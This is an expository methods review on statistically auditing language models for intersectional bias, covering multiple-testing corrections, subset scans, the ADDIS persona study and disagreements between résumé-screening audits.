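This objection is decisive for audits of language models, where a group's share of the data depends on how many prompts the auditor chose to write. Auditors can apply one standard to every group and report the uncertainty separately. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calculates the smallest disparity a test can detect at each group size. The test may miss anything smaller, so finding no disparity in a group does not show that none exists.

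### Bounds that hold for every group at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) puts a confidence bound on every group's gap, with a 95% chance that all the bounds hold at once. The auditor resamples the data with replacement, recalculates every group's gap, and records the largest change in any group. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest changes sets the margin. Because the margin is based on the largest change across all groups, the auditor can look at the results before picking any group to report.

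The changes need scaling first, as with the maximum-statistic rule, or the smallest groups would set the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès scale by roughly the standard error for groups above a minimum share of the data, such as 1%, and accept much wider bounds for smaller groups.

The guarantee is for large samples. In one simulation, bounds designed to all hold at once 90% of the time did so 81% of the time with 200 observations and 88% with 1,600. The guarantee also assumes independent observations, so an auditor who reuses names should resample names instead of replies.

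Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging a group as unfairly treated than for certifying a model as fair, because they consider a false certificate of fairness worse than a false alarm. When flagging groups, they control only the false discovery rate. Using data on 6,781 defendants, they applied this method to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. The method flagged young African-American defendants, but also nearly every other group under 25. Much of the disparity is therefore associated with age, and the flag on young African-American defendants is not evidence that race and age interact.

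### Scanning for the most unusual subgroup

A subset scan searches directly for the group with the strongest evidence of bias. In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) start with an expected probability for each person's outcome. They score a subgroup by how much multiplying the odds for all its members by the same number improves the fit to the data.

The scan improves the subgroup one attribute at a time. It holds the choices on the other attributes fixed, sorts the current attribute's values, and finds the best subset of them by checking about as many subsets as there are values. For an attribute with five values, that is about 5 subsets instead of 31. The scan repeats this until the score stops rising. Because it can stop at a local maximum, the search restarts from several random subgroups.

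Kearns and colleagues criticise this approach for creating a severe multiple-testing problem. Zhang and Neill's significance test largely addresses this criticism. The test simulates outcomes from the expected probabilities, runs the whole search on each simulated dataset, and compares the top score from the real data with the top scores from the simulations. Each simulated search can also find a subgroup that scores highly by chance, so the p-value accounts for the search.

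A subgroup can have a low p-value even if the scan got its boundaries wrong. One subgroup found in the COMPAS data consisted of women who were charged with misdemeanours and had risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Their predicted reoffending rate was 38%, but the observed rate was 21% (p = 0.035). There is no obvious reason to include a score of 6 but not 5 or 7, so this set of scores is probably due in part to noise.

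Scanning is most useful when a bias is spread thinly over related groups. Zhang and Neill planted a bias in 100 observations and compared the scan with a lasso, a regression that drops weak terms. They gave the lasso every interaction of up to four attributes. When they spread the bias over several related interactions, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. The lasso did better when they concentrated the bias in a single interaction of two or three attributes.

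Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, adapted the scan to compare each subgroup of a protected class with the matching subgroup outside it, such as Black women with women who are not Black. A difference between women and men therefore doesn't trigger a flag. But an equal penalty for all Black people still would, because each comparison uses only two groups.

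### Why the largest gap is too large

Auditors often summarise many groups by the gap between the best and the worst. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that this figure tends to be too high, because the group with the highest observed rate is usually lucky and the group with the lowest is usually unlucky. In one of their simulations, a model is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, and the auditor has 50 cases per group. The true gap is zero, but the best group will typically show an accuracy of about 93% and the worst about 65%. The table gives the average largest gap, in percentage points, when every group has a true accuracy of 80%:

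| Groups | 50 cases each | 500 cases each | 5,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 28 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 375 | 33 | 11 | 3.3 |

A model can therefore look more biased by nationality than by gender just because there are more nationalities.

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups instead, because its bias is easy to calculate. Sampling noise adds the average squared standard error to the observed variance, so they subtract that amount. With 50 cases per group, the observed variance averages about 32 squared percentage points, all of it noise, and the corrected figure averages zero.

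Bootstrapping this estimate requires a second correction, because each resample adds more noise to the noise already in the data. In 1,000 simulated datasets with 100 equal groups, 95% bootstrap intervals with only the first correction never contained the true variance. When Lum and colleagues subtracted nearly twice the sampling variance, 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value. They also tested a model that predicts income from census data. Without correction, its true positive rate seemed to vary between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals for this variation included zero.

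There is no equally simple formula for the largest gap, but the auditor can remove the bias by picking the best and worst groups from the first set of replies and estimating their gap from a second, new set. In the example with 100 equal groups, the gap would average 28 points in the first set and zero in the second.

### Searching for interactions instead of disparities

All of these methods find groups with unusual outcomes, and two separate penalties are enough to produce one. To find interactions, the auditor has to replace the overall average with an additive prediction:

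- **Subset scans:** use the fitted probabilities of an additive log-odds model as the expected ones. This model matches the average for every single attribute value, so "women" or "Muslims" alone would score zero. Any group the scan finds then departs from additivity in log-odds.
- **Simultaneous bounds:** bound each group's departure from the additive prediction, and refit the additive model in every resample.
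- **Learning methods:** predict the residuals of the additive model from combinations of attributes, instead of predicting the decisions.
- **Corrected variance:** subtract the sampling noise from the variance of the departures. The result is an estimate of τ², the interaction variance in a hierarchical model.

Boxer and colleagues' comparison would need a second step that subtracts the race gap among men from the race gap among women. The simulated datasets that set the significance threshold must also keep the main effects, as in the Freedman–Lane procedure that Rahul and colleagues adapted.

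### Holding back data

The simplest way to confirm a finding is to search one half of the data and test the selected groups on the other. The correction for multiple tests then has to cover only the selected groups. The two halves must not share names or templates, because one odd name that appears in both could make a false finding look confirmed.

Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose one of 375 cells has a real interaction, and the audit has just enough data to detect it with 80% power after a Bonferroni correction. If the auditor instead screens the cells on half the data at an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05, about 20 cells remain. The auditor then retests those on the other half with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. The real interaction passes the screen about 91% of the time and the retest about 61% of the time, so overall power falls to about 56%.

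It is therefore better to test all the cells on the full data when the list is fixed. Splitting the data is worthwhile when the auditor has no complete list, or wrote the list after reading the replies. For infinite collections of groups, Cherian and Candès suggest growing a regression tree on one half of the data to divide people into a few groups with similar outcomes, then testing those groups on the other half.

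### Asking the model again

A language model auditor can usually avoid this trade-off by using all the original data for the search and then collecting new data to test the results. Suppose the search produces five candidates. Testing each at a cut-off of 0.01, with 80% power to detect an interaction of −3 points as in the applicant example, takes about 2,080 independent replies per candidate, or 10,400 in all. At the highest price Young and Matthews paid, these replies would cost less than $25.

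As with a split sample, the new prompts need their own names and templates. The auditor should also decide on the analysis and the number of replies before collecting any replies.

When Vohra and Ravikiran extended their hiring rankings, they pooled the 600 new sets of four applicants with the original 150. The pooled estimate is more precise, but it isn't an independent confirmation. That matters little here because the original estimate was +0.03 positions and the pooled one is +0.008, so the estimate from the new data alone must be very close to zero.

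A confirmation sample needs the same balance as the original design, as another of their reruns shows. When they repeated part of the hiring audit with reworded instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to drop by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. But the subset had paired the Black names with weaker applications, whose average rating under the original wording was 2.96, compared with 3.39. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

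### Changing two labels separately and together

The most direct check uses four versions of one text: the original, one with the first label changed, one with the second changed, and one with both changed. The rest of the text is the same in all four, so its effect cancels out of the interaction contrast. Rahul and colleagues confirmed their main findings with sets like this.

Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such cases with *HINTER*, which swaps identity words in existing texts and checks that the sentence keeps a similar grammatical structure. In one film review, they changed "British" to "Pakistani" and "people" to "trans women". GPT-3.5 labelled the review negative in its original form and after either change alone, but positive after both. They call this a hidden bias because tests of one attribute would miss it. Across 18 models, changing two attributes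 altered the output for 14.61% of inputs, and 16.62% of those cases were hidden.

A hidden bias in this sense is not necessarily an interaction. As with rounded ratings, two small additive effects can together push a score past a threshold that neither crosses alone. Random variation can produce the same pattern, because the algorithm compares single predictions without a statistical test. Hidden cases make up about 2.4% of all inputs, and a two-label model that gave the wrong label at random in 2.6% of calls would produce just as many. Random errors can't explain the results for classifiers that always return the same label for the same text, but they could explain the results for a chatbot.

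The grammar check doesn't ensure that a swap changes only someone's identity. In another example, the software changed "funny and cute" to "funny and manly" in a description of a cartoon. That swap changes the reviewer's opinion of the film, so a different label is not evidence of bias.

The auditor learns more from four versions of a text by recording a probability or averaging several replies for each version. Random flips in the replies cancel out when the auditor averages the interaction over many texts, but they add to a count of hidden cases.

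### Decoys as a bar for discovery

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines a search with a holdout in a procedure called JANUS. JANUS looks for properties of test questions, such as a long input, that are associated with more or fewer errors. Searching over attributes of users raises the same selection problem.

JANUS first calculates the difference in error rates between questions with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes-or-no labels among the questions, which removes any real link with errors. For any threshold, it estimates the share of false findings as

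(number of properties ÷ number of decoys) × (decoys that pass ÷ properties that pass)

It uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on held-out questions.

Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS with 41 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a reading benchmark. They shuffled the errors 50,000 times so that every finding was false, and counted how often at least one property passed:

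| Method | Passed discovery | Also passed the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| JANUS, 100 decoys | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| JANUS, 1,000 decoys | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

One hundred decoys are too few because the formula counts each one that passes as 0.41 of a false finding. A property can therefore pass on its own only if it beats every decoy, and if the properties were independent, the best of 41 useless ones would do so in 41 of 141 audits, or 29%. With 1,000 decoys, a single property can pass alongside up to two decoys, which makes the threshold more stable. But Benjamini–Hochberg with exact permutation p-values gave fewer false reports than either number of decoys, so an auditor who can calculate those p-values has little reason to use decoys.

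The holdout did reveal one misleading result in a separate analysis of the same benchmark. Questions dense with names had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery half, but only 5 points lower in the holdout.

With 55 questions for discovery and 60 for the holdout, JANUS has little power to detect moderate effects. It confirmed a planted difference of 15 points in 3.8% of simulations, and reached 80% only when the planted difference was 46 to 47 points. More data would help it confirm large effects but not small ones, because the holdout requires a difference of at least 10 points. A very large audit would almost never confirm the 6-point interaction in the hypothetical medical model.

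Confirming that a combination of features has a higher error rate also doesn't confirm an interaction, as Repantis and colleagues note. In a test they built, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to look up codes in linked tables. JANUS confirmed that questions with both a long chain of lookups and indirect wording had an error rate 48 points higher than the other questions. But the model already failed 57.5% of questions with long chains and direct wording, compared with 72.5% of those with the combination and 7.5% of those with short chains. Most of the 48 points therefore come from the long chain alone.

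## One audit of 738 identity pairs under competing tests

Rahul and colleagues had 14 language models rate fictional people, then analysed the same ratings with the single-attribute criterion, regressions on separate questions, MAIHDA, a permutation test called PERMANOVA and their own method, ADDIS. They also ran the tests on artificial data in which they knew which attributes interacted.

### Ten thousand personas and 82 questions

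Each of the 10,000 Indian personas has one of 3 gender identities, 5 age groups, 4 sexual orientations, 6 economic classes, 6 religions and 31 castes or communities. One of 50 templates places the persona in a short scene, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry, and mentions all six attributes. The models rated every persona on 82 statements from five personality and mental-health questionnaires, one statement per prompt. For example, they rated their agreement with "This person is the life of the party" from 1 to 5. Each model gave 820,000 answers, all at a temperature of zero.

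Thirteen of the 14 models have open weights and at most 24 billion parameters, so they are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Rahul and colleagues count the 14th, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as closed and used it through DeepSeek's online service, but DeepSeek also publishes the weights under an MIT licence.

The six attributes form 971 pairs of values. The researchers left out 186 pairs of caste and religion, because religion depended on caste, and 47 pairs of caste and class with fewer than 50 personas. That left 738 cells.

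The audit analysed each persona's answers in two forms, as up to 82 separate answers and as nine combined scale scores, such as extraversion and anxiety. In either form, a cell's departure from the additive prediction is a list of numbers, one for each answer or scale. ADDIS measures the overall magnitude of these numbers and tests it with the sign-reversing version of the Freedman–Lane procedure and the maximum-statistic rule.

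### False flags when nothing interacts

To build data without interactions, Rahul and colleagues started from a model's real answers. They gave each persona the overall average, added the average effect of each of its six attribute values, and added back the persona's own residual with a random sign. The main effects and the noise are therefore realistic, but any flag is false. They made 150 such datasets, 50 from each of three models. In other runs they planted interactions and measured recall (the share of planted interactions a method finds) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). These are the results for scale scores:

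| Method | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion, shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 0.06 |
| Single-attribute criterion, Freedman–Lane | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 0.99 |
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 0.99 |

ADDIS exceeds its 5% target here, but with only 150 datasets the interval is wide, from 4.7% to 24.4%. In a larger check with 500 datasets in each of 22 settings, the rate averaged 4.8%.

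Auditors still rely on comparisons like the single-attribute criterion. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes bias in science explanations as compounding "non-additively" because the gap across many attributes, up to 2.55 grade levels, is larger than any single attribute predicts. But seven or eight separate penalties of a third of a grade level each would add up to about the same gap. Rahul and colleagues also tested a stepwise version of the criterion, based on *ABLEIST*. This version flags a cell when adding a second attribute moves the answers further than the first attribute alone. Both it and a version that compares each cell with the most privileged one produced false flags in every dataset.

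### How fair is the comparison of recall?

The gap between 84% and 32% overstates the advantage of ADDIS. Rahul and colleagues copied the planted interactions from cells of gender identity and sexual orientation that ADDIS had already flagged in the real answers, and they acknowledge that this makes the scenario realistic but not a fair comparison. The criterion with the Freedman–Lane null also produced fewer false flags, so it was stricter than ADDIS.

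A more informative test planted the same interaction in the same cell but in two directions. An interaction along the cell's existing shift moves the combination further the way its two attributes already move it, for example by raising a high anxiety rating even more. An interaction at a right angle changes traits that this shift leaves alone. Sizes are in standard deviations of the residuals:

| Size | Direction | Criterion with Freedman–Lane | ADDIS |
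|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Along the shift | 43% | 38% |
| 0.4 | Right angle | 0% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Along the shift | 93% | 90% |
| 0.8 | Right angle | 35% | 97% |

When the interaction points along the shift, the criterion is slightly better. Rahul and colleagues argue that right angles are more common because most pairs of directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With nine scales, about two-thirds of random directions are within 20 degrees of a right angle. But a model's interactions may not be random, and if a stereotype mostly intensifies what each label already implies, the criterion would miss less than this argument suggests.

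### Regressions on one question at a time

A per-item regression tests each cell for an interaction on each question or scale separately. With 738 cells and 82 questions, that makes about 60,000 tests, so Rahul and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction. They ran the regression with classical standard errors, which assume equal noise in every cell, and with HC3 robust standard errors, which allow it to differ between cells.

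| Method | False flags, scale scores | False flags, separate questions | Recall and precision, interaction in one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 8.7% | 4.7% | 53%, 0.98 |
| Regression, robust errors | 9.3% | 3.3% | 97%, 0.53 |
| Regression, classical errors | 36.0% | 100% | 99%, 0.15 |

The first two columns give the share of datasets with at least one false flag. Changing only the standard errors lowers that share from 100% to 3.3% for separate questions. Small errors in a standard error matter more when the cut-off is very strict. With 60,000 tests, Bonferroni requires an estimate to be about 4.9 standard errors from zero. If every standard error were 20% too small, that threshold would equal only 3.9 true standard errors, and the expected number of false flags per dataset would rise from 0.05 to about five.

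On these unrounded answers, the robust regression controls false positives about as well as ADDIS. It is much better at finding an interaction confined to one question, because ADDIS averages that change with dozens of unaffected answers. The regression's precision of 0.53 is low, perhaps because a strong interaction in one cell also shifts neighbouring cells in the same table, and flags on those cells count as false positives.

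The regression also does well when the researchers plant interactions in five random cells, each in a random direction. When the interactions are one standard deviation in size, it finds 84% of them in the separate answers, compared with 56% for ADDIS. Rahul and colleagues say this extra recall comes with a far higher rate of false positives, which is true of rounded answers but not of the unrounded results in the table.

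### The same tests on rounded answers

Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded their artificial data. For the recall figures, they planted interactions of two standard deviations:

| Method | Datasets with a false flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 20.0% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Regression, robust errors | 99.3% | 59% | 0.20 |
| Regression, classical errors | 100% | 86% | 0.20 |
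| MAIHDA | 96.7% | 76% | 0.28 |
| PERMANOVA | 73.3% | 73% | 0.02 |

MAIHDA and PERMANOVA are slow, so they ran on only 30 datasets. MAIHDA's error rate corresponds to 29 of the 30 (95% interval about 83% to 99.9%) and PERMANOVA's to 22 (54% to 88%). Even the lower ends of these intervals are far above 5%. PERMANOVA's precision is low because it tests all the combinations of two attributes together and cannot identify which cell is responsible.

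The scoring favours ADDIS, however, because the researchers excuse flags caused by rounding only in the cells where they expect ADDIS to detect the rounding. A method that is more sensitive to a change in one question can correctly detect a departure in another cell and have it counted as false. When the researchers relaxed the rule to excuse about 14 cells per dataset instead of three, the rate for ADDIS fell to 12.7%, while the regressions stayed at 96% to 99%. The regressions' flags therefore extend well beyond those cells, but the relaxed rule still depends on what ADDIS can detect.

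MAIHDA and PERMANOVA also weren't run on unrounded answers, so the table can't separate their own errors from the effects of rounding. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, MAIHDA made no false flags when the true effects were additive and the model included them. Its 96.7% here is a reason for caution with rating scales, not an estimate of its general error rate.

ADDIS also does worse when the artificial data follow the real audit more closely. Across 20 such settings, it made false flags in 7.5% to 56% of datasets, even with the excused cells left out. When the noise was still rounded but the expected answers were exactly additive, the rate fell to 4.7% of 2,600 datasets. The procedure therefore works on rounded answers, but it also detects interactions that come from the answer scale.

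Rahul and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, so an independent rerun would be useful. They plan to release the code and answers on publication. In their favour, the main generator builds its data from simple group averages and does not fit the additive model that ADDIS uses.

### What the methods flagged in real answers

On scale scores, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 of the 738 cells (3.0%) in the 13 smaller models. The single-attribute criterion with shuffled labels flagged 52 (7.1%), and only about nine cells were flagged by both. The criterion's 52 flags are not evidence of interactions, because it had flagged 66 cells per dataset when there were no interactions. With separate answers, ADDIS flagged 55 cells (7.5%). For DeepSeek, it flagged 11 cells on scale scores and 56 with separate answers.

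The 3.0% includes only detected interactions, and there may be many more small ones. On scale scores in the benchmark with five random planted cells, ADDIS found 95% of interactions of one standard deviation, 52% at half a standard deviation and 2% at a fifth.

Gender identity combined with sexual orientation accounts for a third of all flags on scale scores, although its 12 cells are less than 2% of those tested. The table shows how many of the 13 models had a significant result in each cell:

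| | Heterosexual | Gay | Lesbian | Queer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 11 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Woman | 7 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Transgender person | 13 | 10 | 6 | 13 |

This result does not depend on ADDIS, since per-item regression and MAIHDA also flagged queer transgender people, heterosexual transgender people and queer men in at least 12 of the 13 models. The single-attribute criterion missed heterosexual transgender people in 12 of the 13 models on scale scores and in all 13 on separate answers. The 12 cells are not separate discoveries, because a table with three rows and four columns has only six independent interaction contrasts. The cell for queer transgender people shows the strongest evidence of a separate effect, as it stayed significant in all 13 models after a term for queer men was added to the additive model.

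Contradictory descriptions probably cause some of the flags. Nine models departed from additivity for men described as lesbian, but none did for women described as lesbian. Rahul and colleagues point out that none of their three main cells is contradictory. But the contradictory cells are in the same table, so they affect the averages used to predict the others. Repeating the analysis without them would show how much they change the results.

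The models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted, agreeable and empathetic, and less anxious, than the separate effects of the two labels predict. The differences are small. In a typical model, the anxiety score is 0.28 points lower than predicted on a 0-to-21 scale. One benign explanation is that the labels overlap. Many people use "queer" to include transgender people, so the word may add less information about a transgender person than about a man. A higher extraversion rating is also not obviously harmful, and the audit did not measure any decisions about the personas.

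### New personas and new wording

In a repeat of the audit in five models with 5,000 new personas, about half of the flagged cells were significant again (52% with separate answers and 51% on scale scores). The main cells recurred more consistently. Both transgender cells recurred in all five models with separate answers and on scale scores, and the cell for queer men recurred in all five with separate answers and in four on scale scores.

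The failure of half the flags to recur is only weak evidence that they were false positives, because the new sample was half the size of the original. For a test of one outcome, the threshold for 738 cells is about 4 standard errors. A true departure of 4 standard errors in the original sample would be only 2.8 in the new one, and would pass the threshold again about one time in eight. A flag that does recur may still reflect rounding effects, because the answer scale is the same in both samples.

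Rewording changed the interpretation more. Rahul and colleagues reworded the templates, questions and instructions in two new ways, kept the identity labels, and tested 3,000 personas on 12 models. At least two of four key gender-and-orientation cells still interacted in 10 models under one version and in 8 under the other. But the lower anxiety rating for queer transgender people, present in 7 of the 12 models under the original wording, remained in only 5 and 1, respectively. They conclude that the direction of an interaction depends on the wording, but these counts show only that the effect often weakens or disappears, not that it reverses. Either way, an auditor who used a single wording could not safely say that the two identities compound or offset each other.

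The 50 templates were another possible source of error, since they changed the answers more than identity did in almost every model. When the researchers added a term for each template, 94% to 100% of the flagged cells stayed significant. Like a random intercept, this adjustment does not let the interaction differ between templates. A stricter test reverses the residuals of each template together, and 75% to 100% of the flagged cells stayed significant under it.

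### The caste interaction that the screen missed

No cell involving caste was significant in more than 4 of the 13 models. With 31 castes and six classes, each combination has only about 54 personas. ADDIS flagged the cell for poor working-class Dalits (a group that the caste system has historically confined to stigmatised work) in two models on separate answers and in none on scale scores.

Rahul and colleagues then tested pairs of labels with four matched versions of each persona. They measured the size of the interaction across the answers, corrected for noise:

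| Labels changed | Median size | Models where it exceeds the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class (reference) | 0.47 | |

The interaction between caste and class is nearly as large as the main gender interaction. Models gave poor Dalit personas higher conscientiousness and lower extraversion and neuroticism than would be expected from the separate effects of the two labels. The direction of the effect on anxiety and depression varied by model.

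This test could find what the screen missed for two reasons. Matching cancels differences between scenes and between the other attributes. The test also compares the extremes, Brahmin (the traditional top of the hierarchy) with Dalit and rich with poor. ADDIS measures each cell against averages over every caste and class, which gives a smaller number, as in the applicant example.

The reference contrast may be too low a baseline. Rounding and the ends of a scale distort answers more when each label has a large effect of its own. Moving from adult to senior citizen, or up one step in class, probably changes the ratings much less than moving from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor. Part of the difference between 2.10 and 0.47 could therefore come from the answer scale. For the three main gender cells, the researchers checked this with ordinal models, which treat answers as ordered categories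 instead of numbers, and the direction stayed the same. The caste result needs the same check, and because it covers only one pair of castes and one pair of classes, it is weak evidence about the other 29 castes.

The researchers also applied HINTER's rule for hidden biases to these sets of four versions. The rule flagged all four contrasts in every model, including the reference, and flagged nearly every question in simulated additive data.

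### Additive compared with what?

The few flags from ADDIS seem to conflict with the results of another additivity test. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans, described by one, two or three identity labels, would answer survey questions, and compared the predictions with real responses. In 75% to 81% of cases with two labels, such as Black and Republican, the model's error resembled its error for one of the labels more than the sum of both errors.

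The single label would win fairly often from noise alone, so the researchers simulated both extremes for GPT-4o-mini. It would win 40% of the time if the model added the two errors perfectly, and 84% if the model ignored one label completely. It actually won 78% of the time. By contrast, the opinions of real groups were close to additive.

The two studies can both be right because they estimate the separate effects differently. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measure each label's effect in prompts that mention nothing else. Rahul and colleagues average it over personas that all have six labels. Suppose age affects a model's output when a prompt gives only age, but not when it also gives gender. The first method would show that the effects aren't additive, while the second would show no age effect and no interaction, because every persona has a stated gender. A low count from ADDIS therefore doesn't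 show that every part of a person's identity affects the model's output.

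## Why hiring audits of language models disagree

Rahul and colleagues disagree with Rennard and Xypolopoulos about whether identity effects are additive. Hiring audits also disagree about the simpler question of whom a model favours. Since 2024, researchers have variously reported that language models favour White men, favour women but penalise Black men, or favour both women and racial minorities. Part of this conflict comes from how the researchers tested and counted their results, and the rest from differences between the models, tasks and names they used.

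### What "85% of the time" means

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Wilson and Caliskan put a name such as Keisha Williams or Brent Williams at the top of 554 résumés and ranked the résumés by their similarity to 571 job descriptions. They used 20 first names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Nine occupations gave 39,814 pairs of a résumé and a job description, and testing each pair with all 80 names took about 3.2 million comparisons. They counted the top 10% of résumés for each job as selected.

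These comparisons produced only 27 tests of race bias, one for each model in each occupation. Each was a chi-square test, which checks whether the selected résumés split between two groups more unevenly than chance would explain. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests, and women's names did in 11.1%.

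The figure of 85.1% is therefore a share of tests, but much of the coverage describes it as if it were a selection rate. The University of Washington wrote that the models "favored white-associated names 85% of the time". *AI Resume Screening Tools Biased Against Black Male Names, Study Finds* (People of Color in Tech, 2024) said that résumés with white male names "were selected 85% of the time", which also leaves white women out of the result. Wilson and Caliskan used similar wording themselves in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), writing that Black men's names, compared with white men's, "were selected 0% of the time". Black men's names had a significant advantage in none of the 27 tests, but this does not mean that the models never selected them.

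Almost all the percentages in the original paper match a whole number of tests out of 27. For example, 51.9% is 14 tests and 11.1% is 3. The main race result is an exception, because the 85.1% for White names fits 23 tests but the 8.6% for Black names would be 2.3. Since 8.6% matches 7 out of 81, the race figures may combine three sets of 27 tests. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which is too small to change the conclusion.

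### Why a count of significant tests does not measure bias

The number of significant tests depends on sample size as well as bias. Suppose the selected résumés split 51% to 49% in favour of White names in every occupation. A chi-square test would detect this White advantage about 4% of the time with 160 independent selections, about 45% of the time with 8,320, and almost always with 105,000. An auditor could therefore report the same small bias as favouring White names in 4% of tests or in nearly 100%.

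The sample sizes in Wilson and Caliskan's tests could differ widely, depending on whether each test pools jobs. The top 10% for one teaching job contains 160 résumés. If each test pools all the jobs in an occupation, it covers 8,320 selections for teachers and about 105,000 for accountants. Wilson and Caliskan also plot the difference in selection rates for each test, which is better evidence of how much the names matter than the headline percentages.

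The selections are also not independent, because the same 80 names appear on every résumé. Suppose race has no effect, but the chance of selection varies between names with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around the average of 10%. One set of 40 names would usually be selected slightly more often than the other by luck. Chi-square tests would report a racial bias in more than a third of audits with the teachers' sample size and in nearly four-fifths with the accountants'. The nine occupations would not provide separate checks, because the same set of names would have the advantage in all of them. The three models are not independent either, because all of them derive from Mistral-7B and one is a further-trained version of another.

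Correcting for the number of tests would not solve this, because 27 valid tests at a cut-off of 0.05 should produce only one or two false positives, far fewer than 23. A better analysis would calculate one selection rate per name and compare the 40 White names with the 40 Black names.

### How the choice of names reversed the race result

In their main analysis, Wilson and Caliskan used White first names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. They then replaced the White names with rarer ones that matched the Black men's names in frequency. After this change, Black names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the tests (14 of 27) and White names in 22.2% (6 of 27).

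The better list depends on the question. If White applicants have more common names, a preference for common names harms Black applicants even if the model doesn't associate those names with race. The first list is therefore closer to what an employer would see, while the second is closer to a test of whether racial association matters when names are equally familiar. Neither list isolates race, because replacing 40 names also changes the age and social class they suggest.

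Name frequency is also hard to match. "May", a White woman's name on the first list, appears about 281 million times, more than "John", presumably because the count includes the month and the verb. "John Williams" appears 643,330 times in the same text and "May Williams" 4,494 times. The Black men's list includes "Mohammad Williams", which appears three times. A model could treat that name differently because the combination is unusual or because it suggests a religion.

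The gap between Black women's and Black men's names is harder to attribute to frequency. Black women's names had a significant advantage in 18 tests and a disadvantage in 4. Wilson and Caliskan describe the two lists as about equally common, but the median Black man's first name appears nearly four times as often as the median Black woman's. If more common names simply did better, Black men's names should have had the advantage.

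In Wilson and Caliskan's widely quoted comparison between White and Black men, White men's names had a significant advantage in all 27 tests, but the White names were also more common. They repeated the analysis with equally common names for race and gender separately, but not for each combination of the two, so they did not test whether this advantage remains when the names are equally common.

### Was the bias more than the sum of its parts?

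Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the sum of race and gender biases does not explain the intersectional ones. Their evidence is a set of comparisons between pairs of groups:

| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black men and Black women | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
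| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| All men and all women | 14 | 3 | 10 |

The audit did not test for an interaction, because none of its tests compares one gap between groups with another. The first four rows suggest an interaction, since women's advantage seems larger among Black names than among White names. But the counts cannot replace a test, because they do not measure the size of women's advantage in either group.

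The counts can be misleading. In the last row, women's names were ahead more often than men's within each race, but men's names were ahead more often overall. This is most likely because each comparison used a different pool of résumés, so the cutoff for the top 10% was a different similarity score. When all 80 names were ranked together, White names probably took most of the top places, which would give more weight to the gender gap among the highest-scoring White names.

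A proper test could reuse the same similarity scores. An auditor would put all four groups in one pool and calculate the interaction contrast from one selection rate per name.

### 361,000 résumés and a gap of 0.3 points

An and colleagues had a much larger sample of résumés. They gave about 361,000 fictitious ones randomly drawn work histories, education and skills, and assigned each a name from one of four equal groups. GPT-3.5 scored them from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. The researchers then fitted the regression

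score = job + state + last job title + identity + résumé characteristics + noise

They fitted it three times, with identity defined in different ways:

| Groups compared | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| All women and Black men, compared with white men | +0.099 |
| Women, compared with men | +0.452 |
| Black applicants, compared with white applicants | −0.074 |
| Black women, compared with white men | +0.379 |
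| White women, compared with white men | +0.223 |
| Black men, compared with white men | −0.303 |

The second and third rows come from one regression and the last three from another. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that GPT-3.5 slightly favours disadvantaged groups and miss the penalty for Black men.

An and colleagues report these gaps but not the interaction, which readers can calculate as 0.379 − 0.223 + 0.303 = +0.459 points. Its standard error can be estimated from the Black–white gap of −0.074, which is significant at the 10% level but not at 5% and so has a standard error of about 0.04. The interaction's standard error is twice that, or about 0.08, which puts the interaction five or six standard errors from zero. This is strong evidence of an interaction if differences between individual names add little error.

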